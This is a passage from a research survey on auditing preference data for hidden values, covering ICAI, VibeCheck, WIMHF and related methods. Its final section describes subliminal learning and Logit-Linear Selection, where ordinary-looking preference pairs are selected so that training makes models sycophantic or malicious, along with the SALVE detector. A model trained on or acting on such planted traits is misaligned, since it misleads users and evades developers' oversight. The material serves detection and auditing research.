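| is overly general and vague | 26.1% (23.1%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |
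| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
| promotes divisive political statements | 39.2% (6.6%) | 52.2% (1.8%) | 50.0% (0.9%) |

The preference for length on Arena agrees well with the result from Feedback Forensics. The fixed list of 40 traits had nothing quite like the principles about neutrality. PRISM participants tended to choose the response that put neutrality first, while Arena voters tended to reject it. Both groups rejected vague answers about three times in four, so PRISM participants don't seem to have been rewarding evasiveness in general.

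The results on assertiveness are less clear. Arena voters favoured a definitive stance without nuance in 57% of about 580 relevant pairs, which is more than chance would explain. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the voters may have been reacting against models that hedge too much. The AlpacaEval figure looks similar but comes from only about 70 pairs. The researchers also observe that Arena voters, unlike PRISM participants, did not on average reject divisive political statements. That finding rests on about 92 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 62%.

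Retesting on more data can overturn a principle. When Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI on samples of 65 AlpacaEval pairs, a principle favouring redundant information came first in two of the constitutions they printed. On all 648 pairs, a similar principle, "contains redundant information", applied to about 47 and matched the label in only 21 of them. The retest used a weaker model to apply the principles and slightly different wording, so the first result wasn't necessarily due to chance, but an auditor who had stopped at 65 pairs would have reported a bias that the full data don't support.

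It also mattered that the researchers chose principles by hand, because ICAI's default filter would have removed the principle about divisive political statements from all three datasets, where its coverage never reached 10%. Most conversations aren't about politics, so a rule for political answers will usually have low coverage even if annotators follow it strictly. The default settings therefore suit preferences about style better than preferences about contested values. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of biases concerning gender or minorities, but warn users not to treat a constitution without harmful principles as a sign that the data contain none.

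### Groups and individuals

PRISM's organisers had reported that participants born in one region (Group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than participants did overall, and that those born in another (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b lower, but they hadn't explained why. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions separately from 30 pairs in which someone in Group A preferred Mistral-7b to another model and 80 in which someone in Group B rejected Llama-2-7b.

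On Group A's pairs, the group's own constitutions reproduced 77.2% of the labels. GPT-4o without a constitution reproduced 58.3%, and Group B's constitutions 50.0%. On Group B's pairs, the group's own constitutions reached 61.5%, GPT-4o alone 57.1% and Group A's constitutions 37.9%. Most of Group A's principles were preferences for concise answers. Group B's were more mixed, but several were preferences for more detail.

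The gains over GPT-4o alone amount to nearly six of 30 pairs for Group A and three or four of 80 for Group B. Both gains were measured on the same pairs used to produce the constitutions, because Findeis and colleagues judged the samples too small to hold any back. Reusing pairs in this way tends to inflate the results. If 100 meaningless principles each voted at random on 30 pairs, about five would match 20 or more labels. When Clifford and colleagues combined ICAI principles by majority vote, accuracy was 69.5% on the pairs they had used to select the principles and 60.7% on unseen ones.

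The choice of pairs causes a further problem, because Mistral-7b wrote the preferred response in all 30 of Group A's pairs. Any feature that distinguishes its answers from other models' answers will therefore predict the labels. If Mistral-7b is usually brief, "select the concise response" will score well whether or not Group A chose those responses for their brevity. A useful control would be to run ICAI on pairs in which people outside the group chose Mistral-7b. If conciseness came top there too, it would describe the model's style better than the group's taste.

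The evidence about individuals is thinner. Findeis and colleagues extracted three principles each for two Arena users, one with 12 labels and one with 9. The first user's own constitutions reproduced 93.1% of that user's labels, against 83.3% for GPT-4o alone, a gain of about one label. For the second user the figures were 94.4% and 88.9%, a gain of about half a label. The researchers had prompted the discoverer for rules specific to the samples, and some of the rules it produced were very narrow, such as one about getting the historical timeline of the Beatles right. A rule like that reflects one conversation more than it reflects the user. By the MDL standard, three sentences are also a very inefficient description of nine labels, which contain only nine bits.

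### Which steps do the work

Findeis and colleagues tested what each part of ICAI contributes by removing or changing one part at a time. They used three sets of 30 pairs with planted rules (one set neutral, one matching the executor's own preferences, one opposed to them) and AlpacaEval pairs with the human labels flipped. The figures are percentages of labels reproduced, averaged over six runs.

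| Version | Neutral rules | Rules in line | Rules opposed | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICAI | 86.7 | 92.2 | 84.4 | 66.4 |
| One neutral generation prompt | 82.2 | 89.4 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| Five pairs per generation prompt | 83.3 | 98.3 | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| No removal of duplicates | 80.0 | 93.9 | 83.9 | 70.0 |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7 | 69.4 | 31.1 | 40.8 |

Skipping the test and keeping random principles lowered the results by far the most. In the last two columns they fell below 50%, probably because the random principles gave the executor little guidance and its default preferences conflicted with the labels. A discoverer's proposed principles are therefore of little use until someone has tested them. An auditor who pastes some preference pairs into a chatbot and asks what the annotators valued is relying only on the part of ICAI that performs badly on its own.

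Most of the other differences are too small to interpret because results often varied by 8 points or more between runs. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table on which datasets benefited from removing duplicates. The drop from 84.4% to 62.8% with a single prompt is larger, and it fits the researchers' observation that GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled to propose both positive and negative rules at once.

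### Revisions

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) traced many of ICAI's failures to the first step, in which the discoverer proposes rules from one pair of responses at a time. These rules are often too specific to that pair. One favoured the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Later steps can discard such a rule but can't reword it, and random sampling may choose it to represent a cluster of better rules.

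Their first revision prompts for more general principles and keeps the principle closest to the centre of each cluster. The second also changes what the discoverer sees. It subtracts the embedding of one response from that of the other, clusters the pairs by these differences, and gives the discoverer three similar pairs at once, in the hope that a single rule explains all three. It does this separately for content, style and sentiment. Henneking and Beger tested both versions on unseen pairs, alongside a constitution about irrelevant matters such as preferring cats to dogs:

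| Test pairs | Irrelevant constitution | ICAI | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with planted principles | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| 500 with clearly different ratings | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| 500 ordinary harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The gain in the middle row is worthwhile, at about 25 more labels out of 500. In the first row, a difference of two percentage points is a single pair. In the last row, the only one with ordinary human comparisons, neither revision made a difference, and ICAI itself did only four points better than principles about pets. Henneking and Beger attribute this to the subtlety of the differences between HH-RLHF responses. Including the numerical ratings in the first revision's prompt raised its score in the middle row from 73.8% to 76.8%, which suggests that information about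 how strongly a rater preferred a response helps the discoverer.

They also had a language model grade how closely each extracted constitution resembled the planted one. ICAI and the first revision scored 5.0 out of 10, and the second revision scored 5.4. But the planted constitution scored only 5.8 when the model compared it with itself, so the 0.4-point improvement is hard to interpret.

General wording doesn't help if the discoverer has misunderstood the choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator wrote that the other response seemed snarky and dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase in English. A discoverer could easily infer a preference for detail instead.

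Bell and colleagues therefore give the discoverer the annotators' written reasons, where a dataset has them. They also use a similarity threshold to set the number of clusters, and they summarise the five most central principles of each cluster instead of sampling one. To penalise principles that rarely apply, they divide the number of correct votes by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. A principle that is right in 3 of 3 relevant pairs scores 0.25, while one that is right in 60 of 100 scores 0.55. Unlike ICAI's 10% cut-off, this score doesn't exclude a principle just because its subject rarely comes up in a large dataset.

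When shown a constitution from each method, 41 of 51 people preferred the new one to ICAI's. The written reasons may not explain this preference, because half of the new constitution's principles came instead from PRISM participants' statements of how AI should behave in general. People who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness always favoured the new constitution. The survey also measured which constitution people liked, and one they liked less could still describe the annotators' choices more accurately.

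Clifford and colleagues' ICAI+ rewrites weak principles using pairs where those principles succeed and fail. With an LLM as executor, this raised average reconstruction accuracy on unseen pairs only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that explaining each choice in a single pass misses much of the nuance in complex decisions, so they have a language model play several personas that debate each comparison. They then derive principles from the competing rationales. For the question about South Africa's president, one persona might attribute the choice to the preferred answer's truth, another to its caution and a third to its length. Collecting more explanations is useful because later steps can't recover one that was never proposed.

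Kingslin and colleagues tested this on two collections of preferences about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. On average, their method predicted choices better than both prompting a model to deliberate and earlier methods based on principles. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists accuracies for the method including 71.2% on long stories, 74.2% on alternative uses for objects and 81.8% on experiment design. It lists no ICAI scores for comparison, so these figures don't show how much the debate added. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions to the alternatives, but the debaters were language models too, so the judges may simply favour the same kinds of explanation.

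## How can clustering and sparse features reveal values nobody listed?

ICAI doesn't need a list of suspected values, but it can test only the rules that a language model proposes after reading one or a few pairs. Some patterns are too faint to notice without comparing thousands of pairs. Other methods therefore group or contrast texts first and describe the patterns afterwards.

### Grouping pairs by similarity

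In an MIT master's thesis also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Kostolansky (2024) used an embedding model to turn 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF into vectors, then clustered the vectors, hoping that each cluster would contain choices annotators had made for the same reason. Kostolansky then had GPT-4 Turbo write a principle to explain ten pairs from each cluster, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the principle to 30 pairs from the same cluster.

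Depending on the settings, the principles matched 52% to 68% of the labels on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The principle from the best cluster matched 25 of 30 labels (83%), but that could be luck. The average match rate in that run was 67%, and if ten principles each had a 67% chance of matching each label, the best of them would typically match about 24 of 30.

The clusters mostly grouped conversations by topic. Two conversations about ransomware have similar embeddings whichever response the annotator preferred, so they tend to end up in the same cluster. Kostolansky called the result "another, more expensive way to do LDA", referring to a classic technique for finding topics in documents, and concluded that clustering had failed to extract a constitution.

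Kostolansky also tried embedding the conversation twice, once with each response, and subtracting the rejected version's embedding from the preferred one's. The subtraction cancels much of what the two texts share, including the topic. To test both formats, Kostolansky had a language model relabel 10,000 pairs, half under a rule favouring the less harmful response and half under a rule favouring the more helpful one. In both formats, nearly every cluster held about equal numbers of pairs from each rule. However, the test was harder than intended because the two rules could favour the same response, making it impossible to tell from the pair which rule produced the label.

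Another limitation is that each pair had to go into exactly one cluster. The two answers about South Africa's president differ in truth, length and caution, and a single cluster can't represent all three. Kostolansky suggested writing a principle for each pair first and then clustering the principles, which is the order ICAI uses. Kostolansky also suggested sparse dictionary learning, which describes each item as a combination of a few patterns. Movva and colleagues later used that approach.

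### Contrasting two collections

An auditor could also pool the preferred responses in one collection and the rejected ones in another, and ask what distinguishes them. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a general tool for questions of this kind. GPT-3 reads five texts from each collection and proposes descriptions that fit one collection better, such as "is more positive". A second model then checks each description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, to estimate its classification accuracy:

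CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

Here h(x₁, x₀) is 1 if the text from the collection of interest fits the description better than the other text does, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over random pairs. A description that doesn't distinguish the collections scores about 0.5.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 classification datasets for which people had already written descriptions. In 76% of them, at least one of the best system's top five descriptions came close to a human one. The figure was 7% for a smaller GPT-3 without extra training or the checking step. They also used the tool to find that the labels in a dataset many researchers had used to test for subjective writing separate film reviews from plot summaries, so the dataset's name is misleading.

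Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state what kind of difference between two collections of text matters. They built 300 problems, each with a known answer and a more conspicuous but irrelevant difference. For example, one collection might be entirely in English and mostly about sport, and the other entirely in French and mostly about art. When the prompt asked for the relevant kind of difference, such as topic, GPT-4 with a checking model found the right answer in 27% of the problems, compared with 15% without the stated goal and 8% without the checking step. Preference data pose a similar difficulty because conspicuous differences in length and formatting can obscure differences in values.

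The checking model also overestimated differences. For five discoveries the researchers describe in detail, it estimated differences of 11 to 38 percentage points, while human judges estimated 8 to 16. The system sometimes produced near-duplicate findings, listing rude and unprofessional staff as one finding about airline reviews and rude and unhelpful staff as another.

Pooling responses in preference data also discards the record of which response competed with which. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pairs together. It compares two models' answers to the same prompts and looks for "vibes", or axes such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of five and proposes axes, and two cheaper models judge which answer sits higher on each one. The system drops an axis if the judges agree too little or if the axis doesn't separate the two models. It then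 looks for more axes in the pairs where it still can't tell which model wrote which answer.

On Chatbot Arena, Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In 80% of cases, the discovered axes correctly identified which model wrote a response, compared with 72% for ten axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance. The discovered axes predicted users' votes about 61% of the time, no better than GPT-4o's list.

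VibeCheck keeps only the axes on which the models differ, on the assumption that users care about those differences. If two models refuse equally often, it would discard refusal as an axis, even if users voted against every refusal. The method is therefore better at describing models than at finding what annotators value.

VibeCheck can also miss differences that people notice. In an earlier study, 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the differences they had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT might fabricate facts and that it kept strictly to the question while people digressed. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these omissions to the GPT model that proposes the axes, since both concern GPT's own weaknesses. They also warn that repeated runs can produce different vibes.

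### From embeddings to named features

Zhong's two tools and VibeCheck still rely on a language model to spot patterns in a handful of texts. Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, ICLR 2026), instead finds patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on all the pairs in a dataset.

WIMHF starts by embedding each response and subtracting one vector from the other:

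e_Δ = e_A − e_B

The result is a list of 1,536 numbers that represents how the responses differ, but nobody can read it. The SAE approximates it as a sum of 32 learned directions:

e_Δ ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each direction d stays the same for the whole dataset, while the weights z change from pair to pair. Training brings the sum as close to e_Δ as possible while keeping an average of about four non-zero weights per pair. With so few non-zero weights, the network does best by learning differences that recur across pairs. For the two answers about South Africa's president, the active features might represent extra detail, caution and advice to check another source. The SAE can assign all three features to the same pair, whereas clustering would put the pair in a single group.

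A positive weight means response A shows more of the feature, and a negative weight means response B does. SAEs usually allow only positive weights, but Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with this restriction learned many concepts twice, once for each response. Their training objective also makes the first eight features reconstruct the difference on their own, which encourages a mix of broad and specific features.

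The SAE doesn't use the labels, so its features describe the preferences a dataset can measure, and an auditor can inspect them before paying anyone to annotate. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about values, but their features differ. The features from PRISM mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the subject at all, while those from Community Alignment concern what the response recommends, such as luxury or budget options. This is probably because PRISM sampled from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values.

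### Checking the names

Each feature starts as an unnamed direction. To name it, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. To test each description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active and marks which response fits the description better (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither). The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's weights.

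WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity if the correlation is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 passes. The test excludes descriptions that are unrelated to their features, but it doesn't guarantee a close fit. Mean fidelity across the datasets was 0.33, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's strength. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the marks have three values and the weights are continuous, but many descriptions clearly fit loosely.

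Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating names as starting points and reading pairs where the feature is weak as well as pairs where it is strong. They also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate 47 predictive features. The typical rater found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings show that the names are easy to understand, but not whether they describe their features accurately.

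WIMHF leaves a feature out of the later analysis if it has no name that passes the filter, even if the feature predicts the labels well. The audit could therefore miss a value that is hard to put into a short phrase.

### From features to preferences

To find expressed preferences, WIMHF fits a separate regression for each named feature:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's weight, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. Each regression controls for length but not for the other features, so the regressions can attribute the same effect to two features that often occur together.

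WIMHF rescales z so that one unit equals one standard deviation. If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds that annotators prefer A by e^0.4, or about 1.49. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.49 to 1, so a probability of 50% rises to about 60%. A probability of 80% rises only to about 86%.

Standard deviations are hard to interpret for a feature that is usually zero. If a feature is active in one pair out of eight, always with the same strength, then each active pair is about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. A coefficient of 0.4 would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 76% in those pairs. Movva and colleagues therefore also report how much A's predicted win rate changes when A, rather than B, shows more of the feature, with length held constant.

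### What WIMHF found in seven datasets

The researchers applied WIMHF to Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, upvoted Reddit comments, and the training datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. The table lists some of the features, with the change in predicted win rate in percentage points and the share of pairs in which each feature was active.

| Dataset | The response… | Change in win rate | Pairs |
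|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
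| Community Alignment | promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

The refusal feature had the largest effect on Arena. If two responses are otherwise equal, a change of −31 points means the one that refuses wins about 35% of the time. In Feedback Forensics, refusals on Arena won only about one time in eight, but the applier found them in 7% of pairs, compared with 16% here. The SAE feature probably also covers partial refusals and evasive answers, which voters may have minded less. The two studies also used different Arena data.

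Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one model correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. The result for sexual content persisted after the researchers controlled for the refusal feature and after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, which suggests that voters weren't only objecting to refusals.

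The earlier methods could have missed the preference for traditional, cautious choices in Community Alignment. Feedback Forensics has no trait for it, and it was measurable in this dataset because the candidate responses were deliberately diverse. However, the feature combines tradition, caution and respect for authority, and the regression can't show which of these qualities the annotators liked.

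ICAI's retest on PRISM suggested that participants liked responses that put neutrality before information. WIMHF's features show more specifically that they liked a neutral tone but disliked models that wouldn't give an opinion on a controversial topic. They also tended to reject responses that asserted definitive opinions (−8 points). Participants seem to have wanted a model to engage with the question and remain balanced.

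Comparing datasets takes an extra step, because each one has its own SAE with its own features. Movva and colleagues picked 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5-mini mark them on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. This step is a fixed-list audit like Feedback Forensics, except that the list came from the data.

Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well on Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, so a model may receive contradictory signals about the same behaviour. VibeCheck found a similar reversal within Arena, where responses with humour and emotional language tended to win on writing prompts and lose on science and coding prompts. Differences in the kinds of prompts may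 therefore explain part of the disagreement between datasets.

### What the embeddings leave out

Movva and colleagues tested how much of the labels the features explain by using all 32 to predict which response annotators preferred. Across the five datasets they analysed in most detail, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model they trained on the same data. They report that the features achieved, on average, 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applied a similar method to six datasets, where just 5–10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict.

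Results varied widely around the average. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor could reasonably treat them as a fairly full account of what is predictable in the Arena votes, but they leave most of what is predictable in HH-RLHF unexplained.

On HH-RLHF, about 70% of the gap between the reward model and the SAE features arises before the SAE is applied, from using response embeddings in place of a model that takes the whole conversation as input. The reward model scored 0.789, a regression on the full embeddings scored 0.647, and the SAE features scored 0.587.

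One cause may be that WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompt, so a feature for refusals can't reflect what the user asked for. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raised the score on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but changed the average across datasets by less than 0.01.

A more basic problem is that text embeddings represent what a response is about and how it reads, but are unlikely to represent whether it is true. Movva and colleagues therefore removed the prompts they could identify as having objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. If the question about South Africa's president had stayed in the data, WIMHF could have attributed the preference to caution or detail, but probably not to truth. An auditor who suspects that annotators rewarded correct answers needs a different tool, such as a language model that checks facts, although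 such models make errors.

### How much the SAE adds

Movva and colleagues tested whether the SAE was necessary by replacing it with two simpler methods of getting 32 features from the same embedding differences. One used the 32 individual embedding dimensions that varied most. The other used principal components, the directions that together capture as much of the variation as possible. The later steps stayed the same. The figures are averages over the seven datasets.

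| Source of features | Mean fidelity | Features with a name that passed | Of these, distinct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 of 32 | 18.0 |
| Individual dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 of 32 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 of 32 | 4.6 |

Principal components probably do badly because every component contributes to every pair, so each one tends to mix several differences. The SAE can use only a few features for each pair, which favours directions that each correspond to one recognisable difference. The ablation supports using an SAE to get features that people can name, but not for prediction, where the full embeddings do better.

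The researchers also compared WIMHF with ICAI, using the ICAI researchers' code and settings. They took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted the labels in a regression that controlled for length. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of WIMHF's and 28 of ICAI's were significant. When both methods' features were in the same regression, 34 of WIMHF's and 21 of ICAI's were significant.

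The comparison favours WIMHF in a few ways. WIMHF's designers ran the comparison, and they chose its top ten features by the size of their coefficients after controlling for length, which is close to the criterion they then used for scoring. ICAI ranks its principles without controlling for length, so a principle that mainly reflects length could rank highly and then fail the test. It also seems that a language model had to apply ICAI's written principles to each pair, while WIMHF used the SAE's own weights, which can predict well even when a feature's name describes it only loosely.

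The result is still informative despite these advantages, because ICAI missed the preferences for formatting and unsafe responses on Arena, which are too large for an audit to overlook. But ICAI did no worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method had eight significant features there, and in the joint regression all eight of ICAI's remained significant, compared with four of WIMHF's. ICAI's principles tend to be broader, such as answering the question directly and specifically, while WIMHF's are narrower. Since many features from each method stayed significant alongside the other's, an auditor who can run both would learn more by using them together.

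### Why there is no definitive list of features

The auditor chooses the number of features. With 32 features, WIMHF found 24 distinct, well-named ones in Community Alignment, and with 128 it found 72. The larger set didn't predict labels any better across the seven datasets. Because the count depends on the auditor's setting, there is no single correct number of values in the data.

Research on larger SAEs suggests the same. Most of it is on SAEs that describe the internal activity of language models with thousands of features or more, so the results may not apply exactly to 32 features of text embeddings. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of basic features that can't be broken down further. It found that smaller SAEs miss some features and that features from larger ones often split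 into combinations of features from a smaller one. It recommends choosing a size that suits the task.

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's features can depend on the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, a variant of which WIMHF uses, varied more than an older type. However, Movva and colleagues found close matches between two runs on HH-RLHF, perhaps because 32 features leave less room for alternatives.

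Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Different runs still found the same underlying structure but divided it into features differently, so the unstable features weren't pure noise. If this holds for preference data, an auditor can have more confidence in a feature with a large effect, such as refusal on Arena, than in the exact wording or boundaries of minor ones.

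Named features are also not necessarily better for practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods for detecting concepts in language models' activations, using 113 datasets. They added SAE-based classifiers to a set of standard ones and used validation data to pick the best for each dataset. This process picked an SAE-based classifier for 14 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAEs also had no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. The simpler methods could also reproduce some discoveries that had seemed to need an SAE, such as problems in the datasets.

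Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more understandable features are better for steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening one of its internal features. Across 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering only about 65% of the time. The relationship disappeared when the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's predictions. A developer who wants to use a feature to change a model's behaviour therefore has to test its effect directly, even if the feature has a clear name.

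## What can a model trained on the data reveal about its values?

ICAI and WIMHF both work on the preference pairs themselves, which an auditor may not have. Developers sometimes release a reward model with little documentation of its training data. Even public data can be too large to read. The preference dataset Unified Feedback has about 850,000 preferences, and reading them at one a minute would take a person about seven years of full-time work. Data can also carry a trait that no reader could see. In all these cases, an auditor can study a model trained on the data instead.

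### A trait that readers can't see

Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, is the clearest example of a model acquiring a trait that is invisible in its training data. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on the data still acquires the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any completion containing anything but numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction about wolves, and asked it about its favourite animal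 with 50 prompts, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. After training with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), up to 50.4% did.

The effect is fragile. The student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. A student trained and tested with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned them up to 97.9% of the time. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and neither did preferences in Llama 3.1. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, so they called the effect a LoRA artefact. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when training all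 the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

Cloud and colleagues found transfer when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent. Their theoretical explanation is that two copies of a model respond to training in related ways, so a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, including the weights behind the preference.

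Tang and colleagues tested this condition by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The last column gives the increase in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those |
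|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the bottom row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared start. But it is much weaker without one, and the strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. An auditor using a student as a detector should start it from the model that generated the data, if that model is known.

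A trait that is invisible to readers may still leave statistical traces. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A statistician might notice the unusual frequencies but couldn't tell from them that the teacher liked wolves. The student's behaviour is also only a rough guide to the teacher's trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training tends to strengthen preferences for similar things as well. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) showed that animal preferences can also be transmitted through eight kinds of training task other than lists of numbers.

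### Hidden traits in ordinary preference pairs

Real preference pairs can carry hidden traits too. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a technique called Logit-Linear Selection, which gives each pair a score:

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and s an instruction such as "always agree with the user". The score is high if adding the instruction makes a model favour the annotator's preferred response more strongly. Hu and colleagues scored about 740,000 pairs from the public dataset Tulu 2.5, adjusted the scores for length, and kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs.

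The responses and labels were unchanged, so only the selection of pairs carried the trait. The technique's inventors had found that the selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet DPO training on them made models more sycophantic or, with a different instruction, more malicious. The effect also appeared in models unrelated to the scoring model, so starting from a different model doesn't protect a developer.

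Hu and colleagues also built a detector, SALVE. It keeps the model's weights fixed, puts a block of numbers where the system prompt would go, and adjusts them until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then prompts the model to state its system prompt in words, and builds up the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the data best. On number lists generated by teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data and the scores of earlier attempts, never did. Methods such as ICAI may miss such preferences too, because they also rely on a language model reading examples.

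On the selected preference pairs, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a revealing prompt for almost every model. On randomly chosen pairs, the prompts were almost always generic. But the prompts can include invented details, such as a digression about carbs in one recovered from the sycophancy data. The researchers had planted a trait in each of these datasets, so the results don't show how often SALVE would find one in ordinary data.

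SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had barely changed the behaviour of Llama students. The preference appeared when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to those students' system prompts, or trained only their embeddings. An auditor who trains one student and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the data are clean.

### Scoring every possible word

A reward model is easier to examine than a chatbot because it scores any response, including ones that no chatbot would write. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 of them, and Gemma's has about 256,000.

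One small reward model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to words about violence, slurs and profanity. Another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals".

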